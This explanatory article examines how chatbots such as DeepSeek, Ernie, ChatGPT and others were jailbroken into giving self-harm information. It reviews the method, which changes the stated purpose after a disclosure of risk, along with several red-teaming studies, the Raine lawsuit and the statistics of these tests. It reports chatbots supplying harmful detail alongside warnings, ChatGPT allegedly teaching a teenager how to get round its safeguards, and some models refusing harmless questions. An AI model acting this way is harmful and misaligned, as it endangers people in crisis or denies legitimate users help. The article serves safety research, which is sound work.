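# Jailbreaking Chatbots for Self-Harm Information: Why a Refusal Can Fail in English and Hold in Chinese

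## How chatbots refuse, and what a jailbreak does

AI chatbots normally refuse to give information that would help someone hurt themselves. In September 2025, a researcher at the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, used a tactic for getting round this refusal to obtain such information in English from two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie. The same tactic had failed on both in Chinese. Readers in distress can contact a local crisis line. In the United States, they can call or text 988 at any hour, according to SAMHSA's *988 Key Messages*. In mainland China, they can call 12356, the national line that the National Health Commission announced, according to China Daily's *Mental health support line launched* (2024).

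A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. This initial training does little to make the model refuse questions. Refusals come from safeguards, a term that covers anything that makes a harmful reply less likely. Developers add safeguards at several points, both inside the model and around it.

### Where a refusal comes from

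The safeguard inside the model is safety training, a stage in which the model learns from examples and ratings what to refuse. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company, which makes ChatGPT, has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. In December 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, described its own procedure as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and the training process rewards the appropriate ones, making similar replies more likely. Anthropic judges which replies are appropriate partly from people's ratings and partly from data it generates from its own idea of how Claude should behave. Safety training gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests, not a list of forbidden questions to look up. That tendency is spread through the same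 numerical weights that hold everything else the model has learned.

Chatbots also follow written instructions. The company that runs a chatbot usually places a text, called the system prompt, before every conversation. On Claude's own website, this text includes guidance on sensitive subjects. The model must then reconcile instructions from more than one party. OpenAI (2025) sets out an order of authority for these instructions in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It lists requests for instructions on self-harm as an example of a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Under the Model Spec, models should generally obey users and developers, but certain categories of request call for a refusal or a "safe completion", which OpenAI explains elsewhere as a partial or high-level answer that leaves out the unsafe detail.

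Filters are separate from the model. They are usually classifiers, smaller programs that estimate whether a text belongs to some category, and they can scan the user's message, the model's reply or both. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. The company says some content has got past its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. It has also re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The self-harm classifier that Anthropic describes instead detects when a user may need support, and the website then shows a banner with crisis resources.

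Such banners are easy to confuse with something the model wrote. According to Anthropic's help page, crisis resources may appear either in a banner or in Claude's reply. The app adds the banner, while the model generates the reply. In 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT's referral to a hotline as part of the model's trained behaviour. So a hotline number on the screen is weak evidence about which safeguard produced it.

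The difference between a model and a product matters for any test. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four chatbots in Canada, notes that everything built on a model inherits the safety trained into its weights, but that the vendor deploys the model as two systems. These are an app for people, which has its own filters, and an API for programs, which gives more direct access to the model. Some studies have measured different refusal rates through the two.

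The language of the prompt could matter at each of these points. If most of the examples in safety training are in one language, refusals in another depend on how well that training generalises. System prompts are also written in a particular language, and a company can use different ones for different versions of its product. A classifier trained on few messages about self-harm in a given language may score them too low, and a company may set a stricter threshold in a market where a regulator monitors its product. The China Media Project's researcher suspected something similar, remarking that the English versions were "perhaps less regulated". Crisis messages depend more on the user's location than on language, although an app may guess one from the other. In August 2025 OpenAI had begun to localise its crisis resources in the United States and Europe, and planned to do the same in other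 markets. The researcher used public apps and websites, so several of these safeguards may have been active at once, and the result alone cannot show which of them worked in Chinese.

### Why a changed purpose can get through

A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to provide information it would refuse to give if asked directly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), reports that chatbots have generally performed well on explicit requests that they should always refuse. It also describes an experiment in which every conversation opened with a clear statement that the user was at high risk, and later messages gave a different reason for asking. Many models ignored that statement once the new reason appeared, and most soon supplied enough information to answer the original question.

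The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* recounts how Annika Schoene, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, came upon the problem. Her direct request to ChatGPT brought a crisis line number. She then changed the stated purpose within the same session, and within minutes had detailed instructions. (This is probably the same project that the review describes, in which case the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.)

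Changing the stated purpose of a request probably works because the model can infer purpose only from text. It cannot check who is typing or what the person will do with the answer. Safety training has to produce two conflicting behaviours: answering people who have a legitimate reason and refusing people at risk. When both ask the same question, the model can distinguish them only by the surrounding words, and a stated purpose is one of the clearest signals. A new stated purpose therefore changes the evidence for refusing, even though the information requested stays the same. A human listener who had just heard someone disclose a wish to die would probably give that disclosure more weight than any reason offered afterwards. Whether a model does so depends on its training, and in these tests many did not.

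OpenAI has since worked on this weakness. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that seems ordinary on its own can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, and that the company now trains ChatGPT to take those signs into account. OpenAI also introduced short, temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation into later ones, because a user can disclose a risk in one chat and ask the related question in another.

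A chatbot can also stop refusing without any deliberate tactic by the user. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". The model might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. The distinction between jailbreaking a chatbot and simply continuing to talk to it is therefore not always clear.

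After Schoene and her colleague Cansu Canca, an ethicist at Northeastern, reported their findings, the developers changed their models so that the pair's prompts no longer worked. This fix may be narrow, and only further tests can show whether it also covers other wordings of the same tactic or the same wording in another language.

### Why self-harm is a hard case

Clinicians and researchers need to discuss self-harm, and a parent who has found something worrying in a child's room may ask much the same question as the child would. If a developer made its chatbot refuse every question on the subject, users could no longer get an answer by changing their stated purpose, but these people would be refused too. Canca told the newspaper that people can have legitimate reasons for wanting such details. Anthropic describes users' intentions in these conversations as "often genuinely ambiguous",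 and it divides its single-message tests into clear risk, benign requests and ambiguous cases such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Its self-harm protocol extends detection to users who want to help somebody else and to fiction with significant themes of suicide.

Chatbots can refuse too much. Zuromski and colleagues cite work by Röttger and colleagues in which many chatbots refused even harmless, general questions about suicide. Chatbots also make the opposite error, because people at risk often do not say so outright. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. Several were generally reliable when a user disclosed a crisis explicitly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

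There is a good argument for withholding the information even from an adult who insists. Suicidal episodes are often brief, as Canca notes, and keeping the means out of reach during an episode can save a life. She has suggested a waiting period for such information, like the one some American states impose on gun purchases.

A person at risk needs more than to have harmful information withheld. According to Partnership on AI (2026), millions of users rely on these systems as a primary or only source of mental health support, many of them undiagnosed or never in treatment. For them, a bare refusal may end the only conversation they were having about their mental health. Zuromski and colleagues call adding a hotline number a bare minimum, and they cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line that the chatbot had recommended, and some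 found the referral itself distressing. They also review a study of 29 chatbots, most of which gave emergency resources but often got the details wrong. Jailbreak tests do not measure the quality of help, so a model could refuse every harmful request in such a test and still serve people in crisis badly.

### Counting failures

Here, a refusal is a reply that declines to give the harmful information, whether or not it offers help. A plain failure is a reply that gives harmful detail. In English, DeepSeek and Ernie gave a mixed reply, with harmful detail followed by a warning to seek help. Studies often group this mixed reply with one of the other two outcomes. It counts as a plain failure when harmful content is scored yes or no, but may count as a refusal under a checklist item for mentioning a hotline. Zuromski and colleagues observe that many studies have treated the offer of crisis resources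 as evidence of an appropriate response.

A mixed reply, which gives a warning along with harmful information, is still a failure because the reader gets the information. It is worth recording separately, though, because it suggests a different fault. The warning shows that the system recognized the subject as somewhat dangerous but gave the details anyway. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues rate replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) instead of using a yes-or-no score, so their scale can also account for replies that are harmless but of little use.

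Researchers usually summarize such tests with the attack success rate, the percentage of replies that are unsafe. If 6 of 200 replies in English are unsafe, the rate is 3%. The language gap is the rate in English minus the rate in another language. If the same 200 prompts in Chinese produce 2 unsafe replies, the Chinese rate is 1% and the gap is 2 percentage points. A positive gap means that the chatbot gave unsafe replies more often in English, and a negative gap means that it did so more often in Chinese. The gap in this example could easily be chance, because it comes from a difference of only four replies.

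Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how often published comparisons fail this condition. Chatbots generate replies partly at random, and some papers count a question as a success if any of several tries gets an unsafe reply. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The 3% in the example becomes about 26% with ten tries, even though the model hasn't changed.

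Errors in grading are harder to spot. Researchers commonly leave it to a model judge, a language model that grades other models' replies as safe or unsafe. If the true rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of unsafe replies it catches) × α + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce unsafe replies half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The reported unsafe rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it flags 90% of the unsafe replies and 30% of the safe ones (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60). On the second, it flags 76% of the unsafe replies and 16% of the safe ones. If the two systems were a chatbot in English and the same chatbot in Chinese, these errors would produce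 a 14-point gap between languages that were equally unsafe.

The distortion can be far greater in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested 50 general harmful requests in such languages on three models. A crude check that counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%. A model judge that scored replies on whether they were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 selected replies from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

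## A hand-run test in English and Chinese

In an article for the China Media Project, where he is a researcher, Alex Colville describes testing by hand three chatbots that he calls China's most popular, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5. He used their public websites or apps, in both Chinese and English. His eleven questions began innocently and grew steadily more worrying. They included a jailbreak tactic that, according to a lawsuit against OpenAI, ChatGPT had recommended to a 16-year-old user. Colville chose not to publish the tactic.

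For most of the test the chatbots did well. As soon as the questions turned to self-harm, all three advised him to seek professional help or talk to someone he trusted, and listed emergency hotlines in the United States or China. None affirmed the thoughts he expressed. One reply from DeepSeek urged him to call and assured him that the people answering would not judge him. The only real safety flaws he found were the two English failures, in which DeepSeek and Ernie gave detailed information and then quickly added warnings to seek help.

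Colville's article is not quite consistent about which chatbots yielded the information. It first says that the three chatbots, "with one exception", refused to yield it through jailbreak methods, but a few paragraphs later it names two that did, DeepSeek and Ernie. The statements conflict if the exception was a chatbot, but not if it was a tactic, since Colville writes of "methods" in the plural and then of a single tactic that worked on both. He may also have counted the English versions as one exception. The later statement is more specific, so it is probably more reliable. It implies that Doubao refused in both languages, though Colville never says so outright.

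On that reading, the tactic worked on two of three chatbots in English and none of three in Chinese. This gap of 67 percentage points rests on only six outcomes. Replies within a conversation depend on what came before, so the 66 replies that eleven questions to three chatbots in two languages would produce cannot be counted as independent results. Colville also does not say how many of the eleven questions used the tactic.

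### The lawsuit behind the test

The tactic came from *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company on August 26, 2025, after their son Adam died that spring. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his loved ones. Their complaint also alleges that the chatbot validated his dark thoughts to keep him engaged and told him how to get around its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

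OpenAI first expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the complaint. In a court filing on November 25, 2025, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued, among other things, that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to handle such cases with care and respect and said the complaint quotes only selected parts of the chats. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

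The figure of 100 referrals does not by itself contradict the family's central allegation. A chatbot can refer someone to help many times and still give harmful information, even in the same reply, as DeepSeek and Ernie did with Colville. It is for the court to decide whether ChatGPT did this with Adam Raine and whether it contributed to his death.

The case has moved slowly. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated it with eleven other California cases against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared questions. He stayed all twelve until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The main shared question is whether GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, was a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs.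 In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed questions that courts had yet to settle, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service and whether the First Amendment protects its output.

By August 2026, the coordinated litigation had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In the latest account, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (December 2026), the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

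Colville's article attributes many of the family's claims to the lawsuit but states others as fact, including that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed advice. It also places him in San Francisco, where his parents sued, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) calls him an Orange County teenager. None of this affects what DeepSeek and Ernie did, since whether the tactic worked on them doesn't depend on who first suggested it. The unproven allegations matter more in Colville's later comparison of the Chinese chatbots with ChatGPT.

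### How easily chance could produce the result

Colville reports no repeated attempts. Since replies are partly random, a chatbot that is equally weak in both languages will sometimes fail in English and hold in Chinese by chance.

Suppose that the tactic works on every app half the time, in both languages, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that one app fails in English and holds in Chinese is then

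0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

So one app in four would show Colville's pattern with no language gap at all. The chance that at least two of three apps show it is the chance of exactly two plus the chance of all three:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16.

Assuming a failure rate of one half, a result like Colville's would turn up by chance in about one such test in six. The further the failure rate is from one half, the less likely such a result is.

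| How often the tactic works, in both languages | One app fails in English and holds in Chinese | At least two of three apps do so |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 9% | 2% |
| 30% or 70% | 21% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 16% |

So chance is a poor explanation if the tactic rarely works on these apps or nearly always works. Nobody knows which row applies, because the repeated attempts needed to find out are missing.

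Another calculation needs no assumed rate. If two of the six outcomes were going to be failures and language made no difference, the chance that both would be in English is one in five, because three of the 15 possible pairs of outcomes are entirely English.

These figures also cover only the case where apps fail in English and hold in Chinese. Two apps doing the opposite would have been just as striking, and Colville would presumably have reported it. If we count both directions, the chance of at least two apps disagreeing in the same direction doubles to about 31% at a failure rate of one half.

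The result is still some evidence of a language gap. If the tactic worked 80% of the time in English and 10% in Chinese, at least two of three apps would show the pattern about 81% of the time. That is roughly five times as often as under the coin-flip assumption, so an undecided reader should become somewhat more inclined to believe in a large gap. The result is much weaker evidence of a modest gap. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the pattern would appear about 30% of the time, which is not quite twice as often as by chance.

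### What repeating the test would and would not fix

More attempts would reduce the effect of chance. If the test used 50 separate conversations in each language on one app, and the true failure rate was one half in both, chance would produce a gap of more than about 20 points only one time in twenty. It would be very unlikely to produce a gap near 67 points.

Repeating the test would not correct for a difference in wording between the two versions of the tactic. Colville had to put it into both Chinese and English, and a small difference in tone or clarity could make one version more persuasive. That would bias the results from all three apps in the same direction, so they would not be independent, and the chance calculation would make the pattern look rarer than it is. Running the same two versions a hundred times would measure the difference in results precisely, but it would not show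 whether the language or the wording caused it. To separate the two, a tester needs many different requests and translations that other people have checked.

The order of the attempts could matter too. Colville writes that the tactic "had failed" when he tried it in Chinese, which suggests that he tried Chinese first. If so, he may have been better at it when he tried English. A tester working by hand also tends to react to each reply, so two conversations that start from the same list of questions can end up with different ones. A script, or a random order of languages, would remove most of this problem.

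Colville also decided for himself what counted as detailed information. Because he knew which language he was reading, he might have judged a vague answer harmless in one language and its equivalent a failure in the other. The usual remedy is to have several people grade the replies without knowing which app produced them. Hiding the language as well would require translation, which can change how specific a reply seems. With no published transcripts, nobody can regrade the replies now.

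Colville had a good reason to withhold the tactic, since anyone could have copied it. But he could have reported the number of attempts, their dates, the settings he used and the version of every model (he gives only Ernie's) without revealing the tactic. He could also have shared the transcripts privately with another researcher. This would be reasonable to ask of a formal study, though it is perhaps a lot to ask of a short article by a researcher who wanted to see how some popular apps behaved.

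A test like this is much better at finding a weakness than at ruling one out. One harmful reply, if accurately reported, shows that an app could give one, so on Colville's account DeepSeek and Ernie had a real fault in English in September 2025, whatever caused it. The refusals in Chinese are much weaker evidence that the apps lacked the fault in that language. Even if the tactic worked 30% of the time in Chinese, with one attempt per app there would be about a one-in-three chance that all three refused (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

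### Whether regulation explains it

Colville suggests that the English versions are "perhaps" less regulated, but he offers no evidence. His guess is plausible, because a company that expects a Chinese regulator to check its product has less reason to test it thoroughly in English, which few of its domestic customers use.

Colville's article also contains a reason to doubt that regulation protected users writing in Chinese. He looked through the sample test questions that accompany China's safety standard for generative AI and found none about suicide under the heading on physical and mental health. If regulation did help, it probably worked less directly, for instance by making companies cautious about sensitive subjects in general.

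Colville also does not say whether an "English version" was a separate product or the same app with prompts typed in English. If the products were separate, the result would reflect a difference between products as much as between languages. If he typed both languages into one app, the same company rules presumably covered both, and the cause would more likely be a filter that works poorly in English or safety training that carries over unevenly from one language to the other.

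A tester could separate some of these explanations by sending the same requests through the API. The gap should shrink or disappear there if filters in the app blocked the harmful replies in Chinese, but remain if safety training caused it. Testing chatbots from companies outside China would also help, because Chinese regulation would not explain a similar gap in their products. Colville's test included neither comparison.

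### Whether Chinese chatbots protect users better than ChatGPT

Colville also draws a much larger conclusion, suggesting in his article that Chinese AI "may be far ahead of Silicon Valley" on matters such as child welfare. In *Secure Engagements*, a summary of the same test, he goes further and claims that the three Chinese chatbots "consistently outperform ChatGPT in crisis intervention". He does not mention in the summary that two of them gave harmful information in English.

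This claim is separate from the one about language, and the test gives it little support, because Colville does not report putting his eleven questions to ChatGPT. He compares the Chinese chatbots' replies to him with what the Raine family alleges ChatGPT wrote to their son. The difference in conversation length alone makes the comparison uneven. Adam Raine's chat history was long enough to contain more than 100 referrals to help, by OpenAI's count, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long exchanges. Colville's eleven questions were very unlikely to expose the same weakness in DeepSeek or Doubao.

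The selection of conversations is also uneven. The Raine conversations became public because a boy died and his parents sued, so they are among the worst alleged about ChatGPT. Almost any other chatbot would look safer if a few ordinary sessions with it were compared with these. Colville also does not say that he presented himself as a minor, which a claim about protecting children would seem to require.

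On the point where the two sides are closest, the comparison favours the Chinese chatbots less than Colville suggests. ChatGPT allegedly taught a teenager a tactic to use against it, and the same tactic worked in English on two of the three chatbots that Colville presents as safer. To find out which protects users better, someone would have to ask all four chatbots the same questions over the same period, in both languages and in both long and short conversations.

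## Scripted and simulated conversations in English

Colville changed the language between attempts, so he could not measure how much a chatbot's refusals vary when the language stays the same. Other researchers have studied this, mostly in English, by sending fixed scripts to several chatbots or by having a program play a user in distress. A single difference between English and Chinese is weaker evidence of a language effect when refusals also vary more within English.

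### Two scripts and six chatbots

Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca, the Northeastern University researchers, turned their early discovery about ChatGPT into a more systematic test in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, a paper published in July 2025 and revised in September. They wrote one script about self-harm and one about suicide, and tested both on six chatbot set-ups. In each script, the user clearly states an intention to hurt themselves, then gives a different reason for asking without withdrawing the first statement.

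| Set-up | Self-harm script | Suicide script |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o), paid account | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o), free account | Held | Held |
| Perplexity | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| Pi | Held | Held |

Safeguards failed in four of the six set-ups on self-harm and in two of the six on suicide. In the two suicide failures, both chatbots gave specific, personalised information. The researchers reviewed such material with a practising doctor to confirm that it could lead to lethal harm.

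The paper is less clear about what counts as a failure. Its text reports that five of six models failed at least once, but its table shows four. Claude is one of those four, although Schoene and Canca write that it gave only general information, with no explicit tools, methods or examples. Under a stricter definition, the number of models that failed on self-harm would drop to three of six. The researchers acknowledge that they had no rigorous framework or numerical threshold for deciding when a safeguard had failed.

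Schoene and Canca ran the scripts in English on a paid and a free ChatGPT account, both of which started on GPT-4o. The paid account's refusals failed twice, while the free account's held twice. If they had used the paid account in English and the free one in Chinese, they would have seen a large gap between the two languages that language did not cause.

Several things could explain the difference. The free account switched to ChatGPT's standard model when it reached its usage limit, so a different model may have produced some of its refusals. OpenAI may also have given the two accounts different safeguards. The difference could also be due to chance, because the paper reports only one outcome for each script and set-up. If each account failed half the time and every outcome were independent, one account would fail on both scripts and the other on neither about one time in eight.

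Schoene and Canca offer two explanations for why the models ignored the opening statement. A model might have lost track of it, which they consider unlikely because its memory worked in the rest of each conversation, or it might have given more weight to the new reason than to the earlier disclosure. In either case, they argue, a disclosure of serious intent should trigger a protection that is much harder to undo. They acknowledge that a user could avoid triggering it by hiding the intention from the start. They therefore doubt whether one general-purpose chatbot can be safe for everyone, and suggest giving people different access according to their verified roles.

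### The same scripts, 100 times each

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran both scripts 100 times on each of five models. Four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the fifth was Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six authors and helped fund another's research, so the authors had a commercial interest in Ash doing well.

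They sent the scripts through the API, with no system prompt. GPT-4o acted as the model judge and marked a reply as unsafe if it contained enough information to answer the user's original question. The self-harm script has nine messages and the suicide script eleven, so each model gave 900 replies to the first and 1,100 to the second.

| Model | Unsafe replies, self-harm script (of 900) | Unsafe replies, suicide script (of 1,100) |
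|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 (0.56%) | 1 (0.09%) |
| GPT-5 | 1 (0.11%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 (0.33%) | 3 (0.27%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 (0.33%) | 12 (1.09%) |
| Ash | 1 (0.11%) | 1 (0.09%) |

Stamatis and colleagues describe this test as saturated, meaning that the models' scores are too close to perfect to distinguish them. They also report that no model differed from Ash, with a *p*-value of 1 in every comparison. (A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally safe.) A value of 1 cannot be right for GPT-5.2 on the suicide script, because twelve unsafe replies against one would give a *p*-value of about 0.003 if replies were independent.

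However, replies in the same conversation are not independent, and counting them individually makes the failure rate look low. GPT-5.2's twelve unsafe replies must come from at least two conversations, because each has only eleven replies, and could come from as many as twelve. So between 2% and 12% of its suicide conversations contained an unsafe reply. This range is the right comparison for Schoene and Canca's table, which scores whole conversations.

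The judge's mistakes could also account for much of the result. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of 1,100 safe replies, that would produce about eleven apparent failures. It could equally have missed some real failures. Stamatis and colleagues compared the judge they used on real conversations with clinicians' ratings, but they describe no such check for the jailbreak test.

Even 100 perfect runs would leave some doubt. Suppose that a model fails in a share *p* of conversations and that each run is independent. The chance of no failures in 100 runs is (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record one time in twenty, set this equal to 0.05:

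*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

This is the basis of the "rule of three", under which the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* runs with no failures. GPT-5 gave no unsafe reply in 100 suicide conversations, so its true rate on that script could still be as high as about 3%, even if the judge made no mistakes. By the same calculation, the rate could be as high as 26% after ten runs without a failure and 95% after a single refusal. Each "held" in Schoene and Canca's table, like each of Colville's refusals in Chinese, could therefore come from a very weak safeguard.

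### Whether the weakness has gone

GPT-4o failed both of Schoene and Canca's scripts in 2025 when they tested it through a paid ChatGPT account, but gave only six unsafe replies in 2,000 when Stamatis and colleagues tested it. The developers had made a fix after Schoene and Canca warned them, which is one likely reason for the difference. The tests also differed. Schoene and Canca used the app and slightly changed some messages to suit the conversation, while Stamatis and colleagues used the API and a fixed script.

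A separate test in *Beyond Simulations* suggests that any repair was narrow. It uses ten questions about self-harm and suicide from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The researchers asked each question 100 times, then asked again, giving a short, harmless reason for the question. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave information that could enable self-harm or presented self-harm as positive or normal. This definition is broader than the one they used for the scripts.

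| Model | Harmful replies to the question alone | Harmful replies with a harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 gave safe replies to about 99% of the scripted messages but harmful replies to more than a fifth of these questions, whether or not the questions included a reason. Some of that difference must come from the broader definition of harm. Still, a model can do almost perfectly on two well-known scripts and badly on other English questions about the same subject.

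A stated reason for the request made the most difference to the two Chinese models. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses more than doubled, and the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose more than fourfold. Because the API test was in English, it cannot show how either model would respond in Chinese, but it does add independent evidence of a weakness in DeepSeek's English safeguards.

Ash did best on the questions alone, but it also avoided harmless questions. In another of the paper's tests, clinicians had rated some questions about suicide, such as requests for national statistics, as very low risk. Ash answered these directly about 5% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models always did. The authors acknowledge that Ash may be avoiding questions about suicide indiscriminately. That would also make it easier for Ash to reach a low rate of harmful answers.

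Schoene and Canca found a similarly narrow improvement when they tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, most models now resisted repeated attempts to bypass their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, but the safeguards often failed on other subjects, such as eating disorders and substance use. Safeguards were more likely to fail when users hid their intention, much as the researchers had predicted in their first paper.

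In the follow-up, the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%. This figure combines all the conditions, so the chatbots did not necessarily give harmful information about suicide in 81% of attempts. The researchers may have counted conditions, since 13 of 16 is 81% and three identical rates would be unlikely if they had counted hundreds of conversations separately. DeepSeek did no better than the two American chatbots in this test, and Claude was the safest overall.

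### Simulated users and the Chinese models

A script sends the same messages whatever the chatbot writes, while a simulated user can react to its replies. This makes the conversation more realistic but means that no two chatbots face exactly the same test. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, used simulated users in a study it released in August 2026. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations in which the simulated user had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured each model on 14 behaviours. Digital Trends reports that the study covered 77 model variants, which would be about 650 conversations each if Transluce divided them evenly.

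To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their users' conversations. It did not receive the conversations themselves. These patterns should make the test better reflect how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, but people may talk differently to Doubao or DeepSeek, especially in Chinese.

Transluce found that current models almost never explicitly encourage suicide. It also found that they reinforced delusions much less than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which did so in up to 82% of simulated chats, according to Digital Trends. But most models were still too willing to help with creative writing and other tasks connected with suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A person in distress may make such an indirect request without intending a jailbreak, and the model may treat it as an ordinary task.

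Chatbots also gave more mixed replies than before, telling the user to seek support but still supplying the harmful material. Axios describes such replies as an improvement on older systems, which more often gave harmful content with no safety message. DeepSeek and Ernie also gave Colville mixed replies in English. Since Transluce found them across many models, this part of his result probably reflects a common stage in the development of safeguards more than a peculiarity of Chinese chatbots in English.

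The Chinese models did worse overall in Transluce's study, reinforcing delusional thinking more often and rarely directing users to human support. This counts against Colville's suggestion that Chinese AI may be far ahead of Silicon Valley, especially as Transluce tested Chinese and American models in the same way and Colville did not. By contrast, all three of Colville's Chinese chatbots recommended professional help as soon as the conversation turned to self-harm.

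Neither Axios nor Digital Trends states the language of Transluce's conversations, so it is unclear how far the result conflicts with Colville's. English seems likely because Transluce is an American nonprofit and used patterns from American companies. If so, the result is evidence that Chinese models are less safe in English, and they could still have strong safeguards in Chinese. If the conversations were in Chinese, the result would challenge Colville's much more directly. Neither outlet names the Chinese models either, so they may not have included Doubao, the only one of Colville's three that apparently never failed.

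### When the danger builds up gradually

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested Doubao, ChatGPT and Gemini on conversations where the signs of danger build up gradually. They ran the tests in English on the public apps in July and August 2026, and measured whether each chatbot recognized that the user was at risk and recommended suitable help in time. They did not try to obtain harmful information, so this was not a jailbreak test. The study is still relevant to jailbreaks because Schoene and Canca's scripts also place the evidence of danger in an earlier message.

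Liu and colleagues wrote eight conversations in which the risk of suicide rises over five messages. Four state the risk more and more directly, and four only imply it or contain contradictions. Four more conversations describe severe distress without any risk of suicide, to test whether the chatbots raise false alarms. Three experts decided beforehand how urgent each message was and the latest point at which a chatbot should recommend outside help.

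Each chatbot received every conversation in three formats. In the first, each message arrived alone in a new chat. In the second, a new chat contained all the user's messages so far, with an instruction to consider them together. In the third, an ordinary conversation, the chatbot replied after every message. With eight conversations and three chatbots, each format produced 24 results.

| How the chatbot received the messages | Suitable help in time |
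|---|---|
| Each message alone | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| All messages so far, with the instruction | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |
| Ordinary conversation | 12 of 24 (50.0%) |

In an ordinary conversation, the chatbots had access to everything the user had written but did only slightly better than when they were given one message at a time. By the third message, when the first meaningful sign of risk appeared, they had recommended suitable help in 11 of 24 cases in the combined format and one of 24 in ordinary conversation. So a model can fail to act on an earlier warning even when it has access to it. This fits Schoene and Canca's view that the models had the user's first statement in memory but gave it too little weight.

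The combined format brought all the warning signs together, told the chatbot to consider them, and removed the chatbot's own earlier replies. Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference, and Liu and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate them. The combined format may also have increased false alarms. With it, the chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 21.7% of replies to users with no such risk, compared with 18.3% in ordinary conversation and 11.7% when they saw each message alone, although these differences could be due to chance.

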